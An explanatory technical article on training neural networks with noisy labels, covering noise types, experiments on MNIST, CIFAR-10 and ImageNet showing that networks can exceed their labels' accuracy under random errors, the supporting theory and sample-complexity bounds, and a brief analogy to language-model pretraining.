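# Learning from noisy labels and when neural networks exceed the accuracy of their training labels

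## What are noisy labels, and what would it mean for a network to be more accurate than its labels?

Learning from noisy labels means training a model on data in which some of the labels, the answers attached to the examples, are wrong. For example, a neural network that tells cats from dogs learns from thousands of photographs that people have labelled "cat" or "dog", sometimes wrongly. The trained network can make far fewer mistakes than the people who labelled its photographs, provided the wrong labels fall at random. If they follow a pattern that the network can learn, it mostly reproduces them. Both results are relevant to language models, which learn from human text that contains many errors.

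Wrong labels are common. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) puts the share of corrupted labels in real datasets at between 8.0% and 38.5%. Careful labelling is slow and expensive, so many people who build datasets pay crowd workers to do it or take labels from the text surrounding pictures on the web.

### How a network learns from labelled examples

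A classifier takes an input, here a photograph, and assigns a probability to each possible class. For one photograph, it might output 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat". The class with the highest probability counts as the network's answer.

Training adjusts the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. For each example the training program computes a loss, which measures how badly the output fits the attached label. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss:

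$$\text{loss} = -\ln p(\text{training label})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to that label. If the label reads "dog" and the network gave "dog" 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. The program averages the loss over a small batch of examples, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average, and goes on to the next batch, many thousands of times over.

Now suppose the photograph shows a dog but the label is "cat". The same output, 0.9 for "dog", gives a loss of 2.30, more than twenty times higher than before. The loss is high even though the network is right, because it depends only on the given label. The training label is the answer attached to a training example, and it may be wrong. The true label is the correct answer, which the experimenter knows but the network never receives. The noise rate, $\tau$, is the fraction of training labels that differ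 from the true label.

### How labels go wrong

Two datasets can have the same noise rate but very different errors. For example, three people might each label the same collection of photographs of cats, dogs and fish.

One labeller can identify every animal but accidentally presses the wrong button on 30% of the photographs, regardless of what they show. Each of the two wrong buttons is equally likely. This is called uniform, or symmetric, noise. With $c$ classes and a noise rate of $\tau$, an example receives each particular wrong label with probability $\tau/(c-1)$.

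Another labeller recognises every fish but often confuses cats with dogs: 30% of the dogs get the label "cat" and 30% of the cats get the label "dog". Which dogs suffer is a matter of chance. This is class-conditional noise, where the error probabilities depend on the true class and on nothing else about the photograph. A table with a row for each true class and a column for each training label, the transition matrix, describes it completely:

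$$T_{ij} = P(\text{training label } j \mid \text{true label } i)$$

The last labeller calls every poodle a cat and gets everything else right. The chance of an error now depends on the individual photograph $x$, so the noise is described by $P(\text{training label } j \mid \text{true label } i,\, x)$ and is called instance-dependent. If poodles make up 30% of the dogs, this labeller calls 30% of dogs cats, the same overall rate as the labeller who confuses cats and dogs by chance.

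| Labeller | Poodles labelled "cat" | Other dogs labelled "cat" | All dogs labelled "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand slips | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Confuses cats and dogs | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Calls every poodle a cat | 100% | 0% | 30% |

A network can learn the poodle labeller's rule because curly fur is visible in the picture, but nothing in a picture shows that a labeller's finger slipped. A systematic error is one that can be predicted from the input, so a network can learn to reproduce it. *Can VLM Pseudo-Labels Train a Time-Series QA Model That Outperforms the VLM?* (2025), a paper about training one model on another's answers, similarly states that whether a network fits wrong labels depends on whether the errors are consistently related to characteristics of the inputs.

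Instance-dependent noise is systematic error only when a wrong label becomes the usual one for some kind of input. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, reduce the contrast of a dog photograph step by step until the fur, snout and ears disappear and the silhouette resembles a black cat. If a slight reduction misleads one labeller in five, the errors depend on the photograph, but "dog" is still the usual label for photographs like it. If a large reduction misleads nearly everybody, the data contain a rule that dark silhouettes are cats. Class-conditional noise can also become systematic. If the labeller who confuses cats and dogs had written "cat" on 60% of the dogs, "cat" would be the best prediction of the label for any dog.

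Real labellers are closer to the poodle case than most experiments assume. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), Wei, Zhu and colleagues had crowd workers relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. They grouped similar-looking images within each class and compared the errors across groups with what they would expect if errors depended only on the class. The difference was far larger than chance would explain ($p = 1.8 \times 10^{-36}$), so the errors also depend on the image. But with this many images, even a modest dependence would give a tiny $p$-value, so the test doesn't show how many of the errors a network could learn to predict.

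### Why labels look like a ceiling

The loss rewards agreement with the training labels, which are the network's only information about the right answers. A network that agreed with every label would be correct on exactly those training photographs whose labels are correct. The accuracy of the labels therefore seems to be an upper limit on the accuracy of any model trained on them.

In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) conclude that a network can be more accurate than its labels, "provided the teacher's errors are random", although they say one would intuitively expect the labels to set a ceiling. They base this conclusion on a test with handwritten digits in which the network was far more accurate than its deliberately corrupted labels. They had a practical reason to doubt the ceiling, because they wanted to train a network to grade photographs of the retina for diabetic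 eye disease, using doctors' grades as labels. Two doctors who looked at the same image agreed only 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who looked at the same image again later agreed with the earlier grade 70.7% of the time, so any ceiling set by these labels would be low.

The ceiling argument is weakest where it moves from training photographs to new ones. A new photograph has no label to match, so the network has to apply what it learned from the old ones. The labeller with the unsteady hand labels 70% of the dog photographs "dog", 15% "cat" and 15% "fish", and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the mislabelled ones. The network therefore gets the lowest average loss on dogs by giving those classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15. If it learned these probabilities perfectly, "dog" would always be its top class, and it would get every dog right despite training on labels that are wrong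 for 30% of dogs. The poodle labeller labels every poodle in the training data "cat", so the network gets the lowest loss by giving "cat" a probability of 1, and a network that learned this would get poodles wrong.

The accuracy of the labels therefore does not logically limit the accuracy of the network, but a real network might memorize the individual labels instead of learning these probabilities.

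### Agreement with the labels and accuracy on a clean test set

Testing whether a network is more accurate than its labels requires two measurements. Agreement is the share of examples on which the network's answer matches the noisy label. Accuracy is the share on which its answer is right, and measuring it requires a clean test set, meaning examples left out of training whose true labels are known. A network exceeds its labels when its accuracy on the clean test set is higher than $1-\tau$, the accuracy of the training labels.

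Under uniform noise a simple formula connects the two measurements. Suppose a network has accuracy $a$, and an unsteady hand labels a fresh set of examples. The network matches the label when both are right, or when both are wrong and happen to pick the same wrong class:

$$\text{agreement} = a(1-\tau) + (1-a)\frac{\tau}{c-1}$$

A perfect network ($a=1$) therefore agrees with the labels only when they are right. At a noise rate of 30%, it would appear to fail on the 30% of examples whose labels are wrong.

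*Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) reports both quantities for a network trained on small pictures of clothing in ten classes. Uniform noise corrupted 75% of the training labels, leaving them 25% accurate. The network agreed with 21% of these labels and would seem poor judged by that figure alone, but it reached 81% accuracy on the clean test set. For new pictures with equally noisy labels, the formula with $a = 0.81$, $\tau = 0.75$ and $c = 10$ predicts 22% agreement, which matches the experiment.

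A network can be less accurate than its labels without having copied their errors. In the same experiment, the network scored 91% at a noise rate of 5%, below the 95% accuracy of its labels. The errors had hardly harmed it, since it still scored 88% at 45% noise. It fell short because the task is hard for a network of that size, and because it would have to make very few mistakes to beat labels that are nearly all correct.

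The same thing happens with human labels. Wei and colleagues collected three labels for each CIFAR-10 image and made five training sets: three with one worker's label per image, one with the majority label, and one with a wrong label wherever any of the three workers had given one. They trained a standard network on each.

| Training labels (CIFAR-10) | Accuracy of the labels | Accuracy of the network on the clean test set |
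|---|---|---|
| Original labels | taken as correct | 92.9% |
| Majority of three workers | 91.0% | 87.8% |
| One worker, first set | 82.8% | 85.0% |
| One worker, second set | 81.9% | 86.5% |
| One worker, third set | 82.4% | 85.2% |
| A wrong label wherever one exists | 59.8% | 77.7% |

The network was two to five points more accurate than the single-worker labels and eighteen points more accurate than the deliberately bad ones. It was not more accurate than the majority labels, which it would have beaten by only two points even if trained on the original labels. The single-worker results are the most informative because nobody manipulated those labels. The margin there is real but modest, far below the 56 points on clothing pictures with three quarters of the labels scrambled.

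All of this depends on the test set being clean. In *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a speaker on a Tamil telephone call has finished, an estimated 97.1% of the test labels are right, based on one listener's check of 197 clips. A flawless model would then score 97.1%, and a model could score much higher only by sharing the labellers' mistakes. The distortion would be worse if the poodle labeller also labelled the test photographs, because a network that called every poodle a cat would get full marks. The clothing experiments showed this effect when label errors were tied to the features of the pictures. At a 75% noise rate, the network matched 65% of the labels in a held-out set with the same kind of errors but was right on only 43% of the clean test set.

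Because labellers make mistakes, researchers need another source of true labels. Often they start with a well-checked dataset and deliberately corrupt the training labels. Guan and colleagues had no such dataset for retinas, so they had three specialists discuss disputed test images until they reached a consensus. Neither method guarantees correct labels. The TamilEOT listener was wrong on three of the 197 clips. Some disputes also have no clear answer. In a companion set to CIFAR-10, pictures of a man holding a flatfish are usually officially labelled "flatfish", but crowd workers tend to label them "man".

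### Language models

In a language model, the label is the next token (a word or piece of a word). The input is a stretch of text, the classes are all the tokens that could follow, and the output is a probability for each. In an example from lecture slides by Waterloo NLP, the text "The cat sat on the" might give "mat" 0.5, "bench" 0.3 and "dog" 0.01. Nobody has to label the data, because the source text already contains the next token, and training lowers the same cross-entropy loss on it. A false statement in the corpus then resembles a mislabelled photograph. If most documents continue "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" and some with "Sydney", the model trains on both. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) starts from the same observation that different documents give contradictory answers to one question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*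 (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that a large corpus "inevitably contains errors and half-truths" and treats "garbage in, garbage out" as a problem that classifiers and language models share.

This analogy has limits that need examining before any result about photographs is applied to text. A photograph of a dog has one true label, but "mat" and "bench" are both good continuations, so choosing a less common word is often not an error. A classifier answers with its top class, whereas a language model often draws its next word at random according to the probabilities, so a falsehood with 30% of the probability can come out about 30% of the time. People also copy one another's mistakes, so errors in text are not independent in the way that slips of an unsteady hand are. Finally, this first stage of training, pretraining, is followed by post-training, in which developers refine the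 model. Kalai and colleagues credit post-training with reducing some errors learned from the corpus, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

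## How accurate can a network become when most of its labels are wrong?

On an easy task, a network can get more than 90% of new examples right even when nearly nine in ten of its training labels are wrong. Two experiments from 2017 showed this with random errors. One replaced correct labels with wrong ones, while the other kept every correct label and added many random ones. This difference in method has a large effect on the results.

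### Replacing correct labels

Guan and colleagues trained a network on 50,000 pictures from MNIST, a standard set of small pictures of handwritten digits. They used another 10,000 to choose training settings and tested the network on 10,000 more with correct labels. Before training began, they changed each training label, with a fixed probability, to one of the nine wrong digits. They did this only once, so a seven labelled "2" kept that label throughout training. If they had drawn new errors on every pass through the data, each picture would have appeared with many different labels, and its errors could have averaged out.

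With correct labels, the network misread 1.01% of the test digits. With half the labels wrong, it misread 2.29%. With 80% wrong, it misread 8.23%, so it read nearly 92% of the digits correctly after training on labels of which only 20% were correct. At still higher noise rates, the error rate rose abruptly. The experiment used only random errors on the digits, so it does not test the claim that the errors must be random.

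The sudden failure occurs because the correct label stops being more common than each wrong one. At a noise rate of 80%, a picture of a seven has a 20% chance of being labeled "7" and an 8.9% chance of getting each wrong label. The correct digit is therefore still the most common label among similar pictures, although it is far short of a majority. At a noise rate of 90%, all ten labels are equally common and carry no information about the picture. With $c$ classes, this happens at a noise rate of $(c-1)/c$.

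In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) located the collapse more precisely. They trained a similar small network on MNIST five times at each noise rate, using the same training settings throughout. The table compares their average accuracy with the 2017 results.

| Noise rate | Labels naming the right digit | Labels naming each wrong digit | Accuracy, 2017 | Accuracy, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
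| 0% | 100% | 0% | 98.99% | 98.99% |
| 50% | 50% | 5.6% | 97.71% | 98.00% |
| 80% | 20% | 8.9% | 91.77% | 91.34% |
| 85% | 15% | 9.4% | not reported | 84.86% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% | not reported | 9.08% |
| 95% | 5% | 10.6% | not reported | 0.14% |

The two experiments agree to within half a percentage point wherever they overlap. At 95% noise the correct digit is the rarest label, so the network learns to avoid it and does far worse than guessing. With only two classes, accuracy should collapse at 50% noise, as it did in a simulation by Zhu and colleagues, where a simple classifier that sorted points into two clusters scored 92% with clean labels, 89% at 40% noise and 65% at 50%.

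### What a noisy label is worth

A network that is 92% accurate has done far better than its labels, but the errors were still expensive. Guan and colleagues estimated the cost with mutual information, a measure of how much a label reduces uncertainty about the true digit. If every class is equally common and the noise is uniform, the information in one label is

$$I = \ln c + (1-\tau)\ln(1-\tau) + \tau \ln\frac{\tau}{c-1}$$

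With ten classes, a clean label carries 2.3 nats of information about the true class, a label from a set with 80% noise carries 0.044, and a label at 90% noise carries none. A label at 80% noise is therefore worth about a fiftieth of a clean one. By this estimate, 60,000 such labels should be worth about 1,150 clean ones. In practice, a network needed about 1,000 clean labels to match one trained on the 60,000 noisy labels.

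About 12,000 of the 60,000 labels are correct. They help the network so little because nothing marks them as correct, and it has to learn from a weak tendency toward the correct label across the whole set.

### Adding random labels to correct ones

Replacing labels adds errors and also removes correct labels. At 80% noise, only 10,000 of the 50,000 labels in the MNIST experiment were still correct. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) separated the two effects by keeping a fixed set of correctly labelled examples and adding more and more examples with random labels.

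In its most extreme test, "Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise" added 100 random labels for every clean one, and the network still reached 91% accuracy. The random labels came from all ten digits, including the right one, so about 10 of every 100 were correct by chance. With the clean label, the right digit had about 11 of every 101 labels, and each wrong digit had about 10. The right digit therefore led each wrong one by only about one label in 101.

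They ran the same test on two harder datasets, CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes).

| Dataset | Random labels per clean label | Share of labels that are right | Accuracy on the clean test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 10.9% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 18.2% | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 16.8% | 70% (top five) |

The ImageNet figure uses a more lenient standard, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's five most probable. The noise is also milder than it looks, because the five random labels are spread over 1,000 classes, so the right class is about 200 times as common as any particular wrong one.

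Larger networks were more robust to label noise. On MNIST with 100 noisy labels for every clean one, a perceptron, which has a single layer of weights, reached only 40% accuracy.

In these tests, the network saw each picture with its correct label and also with random labels. For a single picture, one of the nine wrong digits will usually have come up more often than the right one by chance, so the network had to combine evidence from many pictures of the same digit rather than count the labels on each picture. Rolnick and colleagues also tested whether repeating the pictures mattered. Using 2,500 clean MNIST labels, they put the random labels either on the same pictures or on new ones and got practically identical results.

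### Why the amount of data matters

The noise rate in the 100-to-1 test is 89%, a level at which the replacement experiments were close to collapse. The 100-to-1 test did better because it had more data. By the information formula, a label at this noise rate carries about 1/5,400 as much information as a clean one, so 60,000 such labels would equal only about 11 clean ones. But if all 60,000 MNIST training pictures served as the clean set, the diluted set had about six million labels, equal to roughly 1,100 clean ones. The labels in the experiment with 80% replaced carry a similar amount of information, and the two accuracies are also close, at 91% and 92%. The match is partly luck, since the networks differed, but it shows why a noise rate alone is a poor guide to how well a network will do.

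A network therefore needs more clean examples when the right label has a smaller lead. To reach 90% on MNIST, Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 clean labels when they added 10 random ones for each, and about 10,000 when they added 50. The whole training set grew from 22,000 labels to 510,000. The formula predicts a fourfold increase in clean labels, but the actual increase was about fivefold. Adding more data beyond the critical size improved accuracy only slightly.

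They concluded that losing correct examples hurts learning more than gaining wrong ones. They also found that, for a given number of examples, clean labels always did better than noisy ones. Collecting huge amounts of badly labelled data therefore makes sense only when such data are very cheap.

### When the wrong labels favour one class

Real labellers make some mistakes more often than others, so Rolnick and colleagues also tested skewed noise. They added 20 noisy labels per clean one on MNIST and, for each true digit, varied how often one particular wrong digit appeared, from as often as any other wrong digit to as often as the correct one.

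Accuracy stayed close to the level for uniform noise over almost the whole range, and fell only when the most common wrong label for a digit was nearly as frequent as the correct one. A picture of a seven is then about as likely to be labelled "1", say, as "7", so the labels give no basis for choosing between them.

It mattered little which wrong digit the noisy labels favoured. The test compared the digit that networks most often confuse with the true one, the digit they least often confuse with it, and a digit picked at random. The random choice did slightly more damage than the easily confused one. This is mildly encouraging for real data, where people tend to mix up things that look alike, but the noise in this test was class-conditional, so a badly written seven was no more likely to get a wrong label than a neat one.

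They also diluted CIFAR-10 with photographs that belonged to none of its classes, each given a random CIFAR-10 label. Accuracy dropped only about half as much as it did with mislabelled CIFAR-10 photographs. Pictures of pure static did no noticeable harm. A network can apparently learn to treat irrelevant pictures separately, whereas a photograph of a dog labelled "ship" directly weakens the evidence for how dogs should be labelled.

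### Choosing the training settings

Rolnick and colleagues trained each network at four learning rates, which set the size of each change to the weights, and reported the best result. This somewhat inflates their results. The best rate was generally lower when there was more noise, which they attribute to random errors cancelling within each batch and leaving a weaker signal.

Someone with only noisy labels would find this choice hard. At 100 to 1, a network with accuracy $a$ agrees with a fraction $(10+a)/101$ of new labels. Networks with 91% and 81% accuracy would differ in agreement by only 0.1 percentage points, while chance would shift a measurement on 10,000 labels by about 0.3 points.

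The difficulty is much smaller at the noise rates used in most later work. Zhu and colleagues did not adjust their MNIST settings to the noise and still matched the earlier results at noise rates up to 80%. On CIFAR-10, they chose settings by agreement with held-out noisy labels, which also worked well.

*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2024), a blog post with the same title as the original paper, repeats part of the dilution experiment. It reports the same trends, but most of its networks scored below 60% at 50 to 1, where the original scores were in the high eighties. This is weak evidence against the original, because the blogger had no original code and had to guess the design of the networks, and the posted code keeps training the same networks from one noise level to the next instead of training new ones.

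### Recent results

Most recent tests replace labels in a dataset of fixed size. On CIFAR-10, plain training then scores well below the 85% from the dilution experiment. *Holistic Reliability Propagation* (Mao, Peng and Gu, 2026) lists 61.9% accuracy for plain training at a nominal noise rate of 80%, and 95.2% for the best method designed to handle wrong labels. At a nominal 90%, the figures are 48.5% and 89.4%. These nominal rates probably overstate the share of wrong labels. If 90% of the labels were wrong and the errors were uniform, plain training could not beat guessing. The results make sense if the experimenters redrew 90% of the labels at random from all ten classes, which would leave 81% wrong.

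Scores for plain training also vary widely. *NCSAM Noise-Compensated Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Noisy Label Learning* (2026) gives two baselines for CIFAR-10 at 80% noise, 59.25% and 28.91%. A likely reason is a difference in training time, since a network that trains for long enough begins to memorise individual wrong labels. The lower figure is still above the accuracy of the labels, but far below the MNIST results.

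The best results come from networks that learned visual features before being trained on any noisy labels. Zhu and colleagues froze the weights of DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabelled pictures, and used the noisy CIFAR-10 labels only to train a simple classifier on its output. This classifier was 99.1% accurate with half the labels wrong, 95.5% with 80% wrong and 76.9% with 85% wrong, but only 10.1% with 90% wrong. DINOv2 already separates dogs from ships, so the labels are needed for little more than naming the groups.

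Freezing the pretrained weights seems to be important when many labels are wrong. Zhu and colleagues trained a classifier on top of a smaller frozen DINOv2, using the set of human CIFAR-10 labels that is 40% wrong, and it reached 91.1% accuracy. When they trained the whole network on the same labels, accuracy fell to 67.4%. With clean labels, training the whole network raised accuracy from 96.1% to 98.2%.

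A stronger pretrained network is not always more resistant to noise. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) compares DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, with older pretrained networks on 15,000 chest X-rays. The score is the probability that a model ranks an X-ray with an abnormality above one without, so guessing gives 50%. With clean labels, DINOv3 scored 90.3% and a network pretrained on ImageNet scored 86.4%. The test then used 40% random noise, which is severe for yes-or-no labels because at 50% they carry no information. DINOv3 lost 12.4 points and the ImageNet network lost only 5.6, which put the older network ahead.

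Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can also tolerate random label errors. In this kind of training, a language model writes a solution and receives a reward if its final answer matches the label. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports good results with 60% of the labels randomly altered. With 90% altered, about 120 of roughly 1,200 problems still had correct labels, and the model did worse than one trained on a single correctly labeled problem. A model would seldom give a randomly altered number as its answer, so such a label probably causes the model to miss a reward more often than to learn a particular mistake.

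In nearly all of these tests, the label errors did not depend on the individual example. When Zhu and colleagues made the errors depend on the image, the classifier on frozen DINOv2 still scored 98.2% at 30% noise, but only 93.4% at 40% and 74.7% at 50%. It had scored 99.1% when 50% of the labels were wrong at random.

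## Why do random errors cancel out?

The MNIST networks classified digits well until the correct digit was no longer the most common label. This follows from the cross-entropy loss, which a network minimises by learning how often each label occurs for a given kind of picture. The network then answers with the most frequent label. Random errors are spread across the wrong classes, so the true label can remain more common than any single wrong label even when most labels are wrong.

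### What a network learns from noisy labels

Suppose the training data contain an unlimited number of pictures that look alike, and a fraction $q_j$ of them carry the label $j$. If the network gives label $j$ the probability $p_j$, its average loss on these pictures is

$$-\sum_j q_j \ln p_j$$

which is lowest when $p_j = q_j$ for every label. For dogs labelled by the unsteady hand, a network that outputs the label proportions of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 has an average loss of 0.82. If it gave "dog" 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each, its loss on the correctly labelled dogs would be tiny, but the mislabelled ones would bring the average up to 1.40. A more cautious output of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 would average 1.00. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, accordingly describe a network trained without any correction as a predictor of noisy labels.

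The transition matrix $T$ shows what those proportions will be. If $r_i(x)$ is the probability that input $x$ truly belongs to class $i$, then

$$q_j(x) = \sum_i r_i(x)\, T_{ij}$$

For a clear picture of a dog, $r$ is 1 for "dog" and 0 for everything else, so the label proportions are the "dog" row of the matrix. The network's top choice is right if "dog" has the largest entry in that row. The true label therefore needs only a plurality, which can be far below half. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, call noise that meets this condition class-preserving. In their example of noise that fails it, wolves in a set of animal pictures get the label "dog" more often than "wolf".

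### How much noise the true label can survive

Under uniform noise, the true label has a share of $1-\tau$ and each wrong label has $\tau/(c-1)$. The true label leads as long as

$$1-\tau > \frac{\tau}{c-1}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \tau < \frac{c-1}{c}$$

The limit on the error rate is 50% for two classes with equal error rates, 90% for ten classes and 99.9% for a thousand. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) explains the two-class limit. At 50%, the labels contain no information about the right answer, and above 50% they are evidence for the opposite answer. The limit is also 50% with more than two classes if all the errors for a class go to the same wrong label.

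Both MNIST experiments stay within the limit. When 80% of the labels are wrong, the true label has a share of 0.20 and each wrong label has a share of 0.089. When there are 100 random labels for each clean one, the shares are 0.109 and 0.099. With unlimited data, even a lead of 0.01 is enough to get the right answer every time.

Some pictures are ambiguous even to a perfect labeller. Uniform noise does not change the best answer for these either, as Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, show by rewriting the formula for the label proportions:

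$$q_k(x) = \left(1 - \frac{c\,\tau}{c-1}\right) r_k(x) + \frac{\tau}{c-1}$$

The noise multiplies every true probability by the same factor and then adds the same constant. The order of the classes stays the same as long as the factor is positive, which again means $\tau < (c-1)/c$. At 80% noise with ten classes, the factor is 1/9. A smudged digit that is a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 1 with probability 0.4 would get the label "7" 15.6% of the time, "1" 13.3% of the time and every other label 8.9% of the time, so "7" is still the most common label.

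Priebe and colleagues prove that suitable networks approach the best possible accuracy as the amount of data grows, at any uniform noise rate below the limit, even when the rate is unknown. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) derives the same limit for a different family of training objectives, so the limit is not specific to cross-entropy.

### Uneven errors

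Unequal error rates can change a network's prediction for ambiguous pictures. Suppose a labeller calls 30% of dogs "cat" but never mislabels a cat. The network still classifies clear pictures correctly, because most dogs are labelled "dog". But a blurry picture with a 60% chance of being a dog gets the label "dog" only 42% of the time, so the network predicts "cat". It predicts "dog" only when the true probability of a dog is above about 71%.

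Priebe and colleagues cite a formula for this cost. With two classes and error rates $\alpha$ and $\beta$, both below one half, the error of the best possible classifier can grow by a factor of up to

$$1 + \frac{2|\alpha-\beta|}{1-2\max(\alpha,\beta)}$$

which is 2.5 in the example. If the pictures were clear enough for a perfect classifier to err on 2% of them, the network would err on at most 5%. Zhu and colleagues prove that the best answer is safe for every possible degree of ambiguity only if the errors spread evenly over the wrong classes, although their rate may vary from picture to picture.

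The true label must also be the most common one for each kind of input, and a low average noise rate does not guarantee this. Angluin and Laird give an example with two kinds of item that the learner should both include in a class. The common kind makes up 90% of the data and has the wrong label 48% of the time, while the rare kind has the wrong label 60% of the time. Overall, 49.2% of the labels are wrong, but the rule that fits the labels best excludes the rare kind, because that rule disagrees with only 47.2% of them.

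Human errors on CIFAR-10 seem to meet this condition for most pictures. In the set of labels that is 40% wrong, Zhu and colleagues estimate that the most likely label is wrong for at most about 4% of pictures. They based this estimate on a comparison of two simple classifiers built on DINOv2 features, one trained on clean labels and the other on the human labels. The estimate is rough because a simple classifier could miss small groups of pictures that most people mislabel.

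### The learned probabilities still contain the noise

Only the network's top choice is more accurate than the labels. A network that had learned perfectly from labels with 80% uniform noise would give the correct digit a probability of 0.20 and divide the other 0.80 evenly among the wrong ones. Its top choice would always be right, so the probability of 0.20 would understate its accuracy. If it instead sampled its answers from these probabilities, it would be wrong 80% of the time, as often as the labels.

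*Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) describes the distribution a network learns under uniform noise as a blend of the true probabilities and a flat distribution. It proves that this network is not calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities do not match how often it is right. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) measured the mismatch in trained models. With clean labels, average confidence was 6.6 percentage points above accuracy. With uniform noise, confidence fell below accuracy, by 4.6 points at a noise rate of 10%, 12.3 at 20% and 24.3 at 40%.

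The direction of the gap fits the theory, but part of it may have another cause. The training procedure also adjusted the models' confidence using a held-out set that contained wrong labels, and no run separated the two effects. Each noisy result also comes from a single run.

Someone who knows the noise rate $\tau$ can undo the blending by subtracting $\tau/(c-1)$ from each probability and then dividing by $1 - c\tau/(c-1)$, which leaves the top choice unchanged.

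### How random labels cancel during training

The same result appears in individual training steps. A network computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. For each example, the cross-entropy loss pushes the labelled class's score up in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives that class, and pushes every other class's score down in proportion to that class's probability.

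Suppose an untrained network gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1. A label of "7" pushes the score for 7 up by 0.9 units, and any other label pushes it down by 0.1. Suppose also that the network sees 101 pictures of sevens, one with a clean label and 100 with random labels, ten for each digit. The ten random "7" labels push the score up by 9 units in total and the other ninety push it down by 9, so they cancel and leave only the clean label's push of 0.9.

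In practice, the random labels will rarely include exactly ten sevens. The number typically differs from ten by about three, which is more than the clean label contributes. With more data, the clean labels' contribution grows in proportion to the number of labels, but the chance imbalance grows only with its square root. Over 100 such sets, the clean labels contribute 90 units and the typical imbalance is 30. Over 10,000 sets, the figures are 9,000 and 300. Random errors therefore cancel only approximately, but the remaining imbalance becomes smaller relative to the clean labels' contribution as the data grows.

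As the network learns to recognise sevens, the random labels begin to counteract this learning, because most of them name some other digit. The average push on the score for class $j$ is $q_j - p_j$, where $q_j$ is the proportion of labels that name class $j$ and $p_j$ is the probability the network gives it. The push reaches zero when the two are equal, which for 7 means a probability of 0.109.

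Rolnick and colleagues describe the effect of random labels as a smaller effective batch size. Most of their experiments used batches of 128 examples, so with 100 random labels per clean one, a batch contains only one or two clean labels. The weight update then depends largely on chance imbalances among the random labels. When they trained a small network on MNIST with batches of 32 to 256, larger batches made it more robust to noise.

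They also simulated an infinitely large batch by replacing the random labels with their exact average effect on the loss. Accuracy then did not fall as they raised the simulated noise, which is good evidence that the damage in their experiments came from imperfect cancellation rather than from the average effect of the random labels.

A low learning rate can also average out the errors, as larger batches do. Each step changes the network only slightly, so the errors can cancel across many batches. In a test on CIFAR-10, Rolnick and colleagues found that the learning rate that worked best with clean labels made training unstable once they added noise.

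### How much more data noise requires

Angluin and Laird worked out the cost in data for two classes with equal error rates. In their setting, the learner has a list of $N$ candidate rules, one of which is correct, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest training labels. A rule can disagree with a label because the rule is wrong and the label is right, or because the label is wrong and the rule is right. If a rule is wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of examples, it therefore disagrees with a fraction

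$$\varepsilon(1-\tau) + (1-\varepsilon)\tau = \tau + \varepsilon(1-2\tau)$$

of the labels. The correct rule disagrees with a fraction $\tau$, so the gap between the two is $\varepsilon(1-2\tau)$. At 40% noise, for instance, the correct rule disagrees with 40% of the labels and a rule that is wrong on one example in ten disagrees with 42%.

The learner has to detect this gap in a finite sample. Chance variation in a measured rate shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a gap half as wide requires four times as many examples. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the full result. The chosen rule will have an error rate below $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of examples $m$ satisfies

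$$m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\tau)^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

With this many examples, every rule's measured disagreement is very likely to be within half the gap of its true value. When that happens, no rule with an error rate of $\varepsilon$ or more can look better than the correct one. The table shows the formula's results for a million candidate rules, an allowed error rate of 10% and a 1% chance of failure.

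| Noise rate | Gap between the correct rule and one that is wrong 10% of the time | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 points | 6,000 |
| 20% | 6 points | 10,600 |
| 30% | 4 points | 23,900 |
| 40% | 2 points | 95,600 |
| 45% | 1 point | 382,000 |
| 49% | 0.2 points | 9.6 million |

Moderate label noise requires relatively few extra training examples, and the number needed rises sharply only when the noise rate is near 50%. The number of candidate rules matters much less, because the number of examples needed grows with its logarithm. Having a trillion rules instead of a million would raise the number of examples needed by about 72%.

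The formula gives a sufficient number of examples, but a better method might need fewer. Diochnos mentions a better bound by Laird, which grows with $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. However, no method can avoid the factor $1/(1-2\tau)^2$. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves a lower bound containing this factor that holds even for learners with quantum computers. *Transitions, Losses, and Re-parameterizations* (2018) similarly shows that corrupting the labels reduces the effective number of examples by a fixed proportion for any learning algorithm.

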